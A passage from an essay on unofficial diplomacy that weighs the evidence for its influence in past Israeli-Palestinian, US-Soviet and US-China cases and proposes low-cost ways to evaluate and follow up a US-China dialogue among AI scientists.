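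Rouhana, who helped run that group, nonetheless finds no clear empirical evidence for Kelman's claims. Israel had strategic reasons to negotiate. The confrontation with the Palestinians was continuing, the Gulf War had weakened the PLO, and the Soviet Union had collapsed, leaving the United States dominant in the region. Israelis and Palestinians had also held hundreds of other meetings, many sponsored by European institutions, so even if dialogue did prepare the public, nobody can say how much Kelman's workshops contributed. The secret talks in Norway began through another unofficial channel, between two Israeli academics and PLO officials. The workshops probably made negotiation easier for some politicians to imagine and defend, but the evidence doesn't show that Oslo depended on them.

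A narrower case from the same conflict is better documented. From 1994, Israeli and Palestinian water experts discussed how to manage an underground reservoir that both peoples use, and they proposed several kinds of joint management. Cuhadar traced one of these ideas to an article in the 1995 Israeli-Palestinian agreement and to the Joint Water Committee that followed. Technical members of the official delegations took part in the dialogue and had good links to the political negotiators, so the idea had a short, visible route from the meetings to the agreement. Earlier meetings had also given Palestinian experts data and skills at a time when they had no official water institution. AI scientists could reasonably hope for similar influence on one technical clause in an agreement that their governments already want.

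**Missile defence.** In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against nuclear missiles, and admirers of unofficial diplomacy give scientists much of the credit. At a 1964 Pugwash conference in India, one of a series of meetings where scientists discussed weapons, two Americans argued that such defences would speed up the arms race. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when American leaders made it in June 1967. The Soviet government later changed its mind, and Soviet scientists who had heard the argument for years were in a position to explain it.

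But the Soviet government had other ways to reach the same conclusion. In July 1967 the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whose secret weapons work kept him away from such conferences, urged Soviet leaders to accept an American proposal to limit missile defences. The defences were also expensive and unreliable. In 1969 the US Senate narrowly approved an American system, which gave Moscow a reason to bargain. Adler traced the ideas behind the treaty to American experts, but we can't infer from this who persuaded the Politburo. The unofficial meetings probably shortened the argument once official talks opened.

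**US-China military talks.** Beijing cut off military talks with the United States in 2022. Sarah Beran, who knew the work first-hand, told NPR that American officials floated ideas for restoring the talks, including at what level they might resume and what they might cover. Her account is unusually specific. At their 2023 summit in California, the two presidents agreed to restore the talks.

Trying out a government's own ideas is useful, but it is not the same as inventing a solution. Both governments also wanted a successful summit. Beijing had complained about American sanctions on its defence minister, Li Shangfu, and it dismissed him three weeks before the presidents met. The talks might well have resumed at about the same time without any unofficial meeting, though perhaps with more confusion about the agenda.

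**Human control of nuclear weapons.** Jack Shanahan makes a stronger claim on weaker evidence, telling NPR that the 2024 statement was "only possible" because of unofficial dialogue. Participants in the dialogue did discuss the question first, and this may have helped the Chinese side see that a joint statement would require them to give up little. But the United States had already declared in 2022 that a human would remain involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government had its own reasons for the policy. The dialogue may have influenced the decision to issue a joint statement, but for now it is fairer to say that it helped than that the statement depended on it. A historian could check its influence by comparing dated drafts from the dialogue with the official text and asking Chinese officials when they first considered a statement.

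### An evaluation an AI dialogue could afford

Few dialogues have money for a research team, and participants may resent being studied. Rouhana warns that questionnaires can intrude on the discussion and make it feel artificial. An organiser can avoid most of these problems by measuring what participants would do anyway. Participants should know about the evaluation before they accept the invitation, and should be free to opt out of being evaluated.

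| When | What participants do | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Separate briefings | Restate the other side's view on two topics; list the options they already know | Where they started |
| Last session | Restate the same views; list the options again | Whether they learned anything |
| Six months later | Restate the views once more; say whom they told and what happened | Whether they kept it and passed it on |

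**Restating the other side's view.** Before and after the meeting, each participant writes about 100 words on what the other side fears and why it might reject a particular proposal. An American might write about Chinese objections to reporting AI accidents. Two Chinese experts who did not attend then mark each text from 0 to 4 for accuracy, using a translation without a name or date so they can't favour the later version. Two American experts do the same for the Chinese texts. Eight Americans writing on two topics each time would produce 32 texts, which would take each marker just over an hour and a half at three minutes per text. A higher mark after the meeting shows that a participant understands the other side better, even if he or she likes its policy less.

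**New options.** Before the meeting, the organisers list proposals from participants' papers and other published work. Afterwards they count the options not on that list, and ask one outsider from each country whether these are new and whether either government could conceivably accept them. Ten variations on a hotline should count as one option. The list will miss ideas that a government had already privately approved, so it is safer to say that an option was new to the group than that the group invented it.

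In the follow-up, an interviewer asks each participant, "Whom did you tell, what did you say, and what did they do next?" Suppose an American says she described a two-stage accident warning to a Senate aide in March, and that a draft bill included something like it in May. With her permission, the interviewer should ask the aide where the idea came from, since the aide may have read it in a newspaper. If the aide can't or won't answer, the evaluation should say only that the participant reports having told an aide. Chinese participants may be unable to name anyone, and pressing them could get them into trouble. The interviewer can instead ask whether they raised an idea with a university, a company or a ministry. If they don't answer, the organisers should not assume that they passed nothing on.

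If 32 suitable people want to attend and there are 16 places, the organisers can create a comparison group by drawing lots within each delegation and inviting those not chosen to the next meeting. Both groups write the restatements at the same time. With only 16 people in each group, the comparison would reliably detect only an effect of about one standard deviation, which is very large. Organisers also cannot turn away someone as senior as a former vice-minister by lottery. They can guarantee places for senior people and draw lots among younger researchers, but then the comparison covers only the younger researchers.

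An easier comparison is between a subject participants discuss and one they don't. The organisers choose two subjects of similar difficulty, such as accident reporting and the theft of models, and toss a coin to decide which one participants will discuss. Before and after the meeting, participants restate the other side's view on both. If their marks rise by one point on the subject they discussed and by 0.2 on the other, the difference is some evidence that the discussion helped, because news and practice at writing the texts should affect both. Participants may also talk about the second subject at dinner, which would make the workshop look less effective than it was. A single coin toss can also pick the easier subject, so the organisers should repeat the exercise at later meetings.

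Before the workshop, the organisers should write down what result would disappoint them. If marks don't improve and the list of options has nothing new on it, they should change the method or the participants before asking for more money. None of these measures can show that a workshop made a war or an AI disaster less likely, so the organisers shouldn't claim that it did in a grant report.

### Preparing participants to go home

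The timetable's last session already covers what participants may say outside, but they also need some practice saying it. In a half-hour caucus, each person can answer the most hostile question they expect from a colleague, such as "What did you give away?" or "Why do you believe them?" The others can point out where the answer sounds naive or too cautious to be informative.

A good answer explains why an idea would serve the speaker's own country, and adds that people on the other side seemed able to accept it. Rouhana thinks this second point gives participants unusual authority because they heard it themselves. They still have to follow the confidentiality rule, so they can say "several Chinese experts" but not which ones, and if the delegation was small, even that may reveal too much.

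The facilitator can also ask, "What news in the next six months would make you doubt what you learned here?" An American might mention a cyberattack from China, and a Chinese participant might mention new chip controls. The group then agrees that if something like this happens, one person from each side will arrange a short call within a week, so that participants can hear how the other side explains it. This addresses the problem Rouhana saw, that people go back to hearing only one explanation. The call won't excuse the event, and some participants may not be allowed to join.

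Each side should choose at least two people to take the main ideas home, preferably one with access to officials and one with more freedom to speak. If only the Americans have someone to brief, the idea may look like an American proposal by the time it reaches Beijing. The facilitators can help by writing a short memo. During the civil war in Tajikistan, Fisher and colleagues report, the lead moderator sent an analysis of every meeting to the United Nations and the US State Department, and three participants later joined the official negotiating teams. In a US-China dialogue, a memo that went only to Washington would look like spying, so both co-chairs should approve the text and send the same version to both governments.

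Officials may have no use for the memo that month, but Capie found that they take up ideas when circumstances change. Participants should therefore keep a two-page version ready, with up-to-date technical details, and know whom to call right after a serious AI accident.
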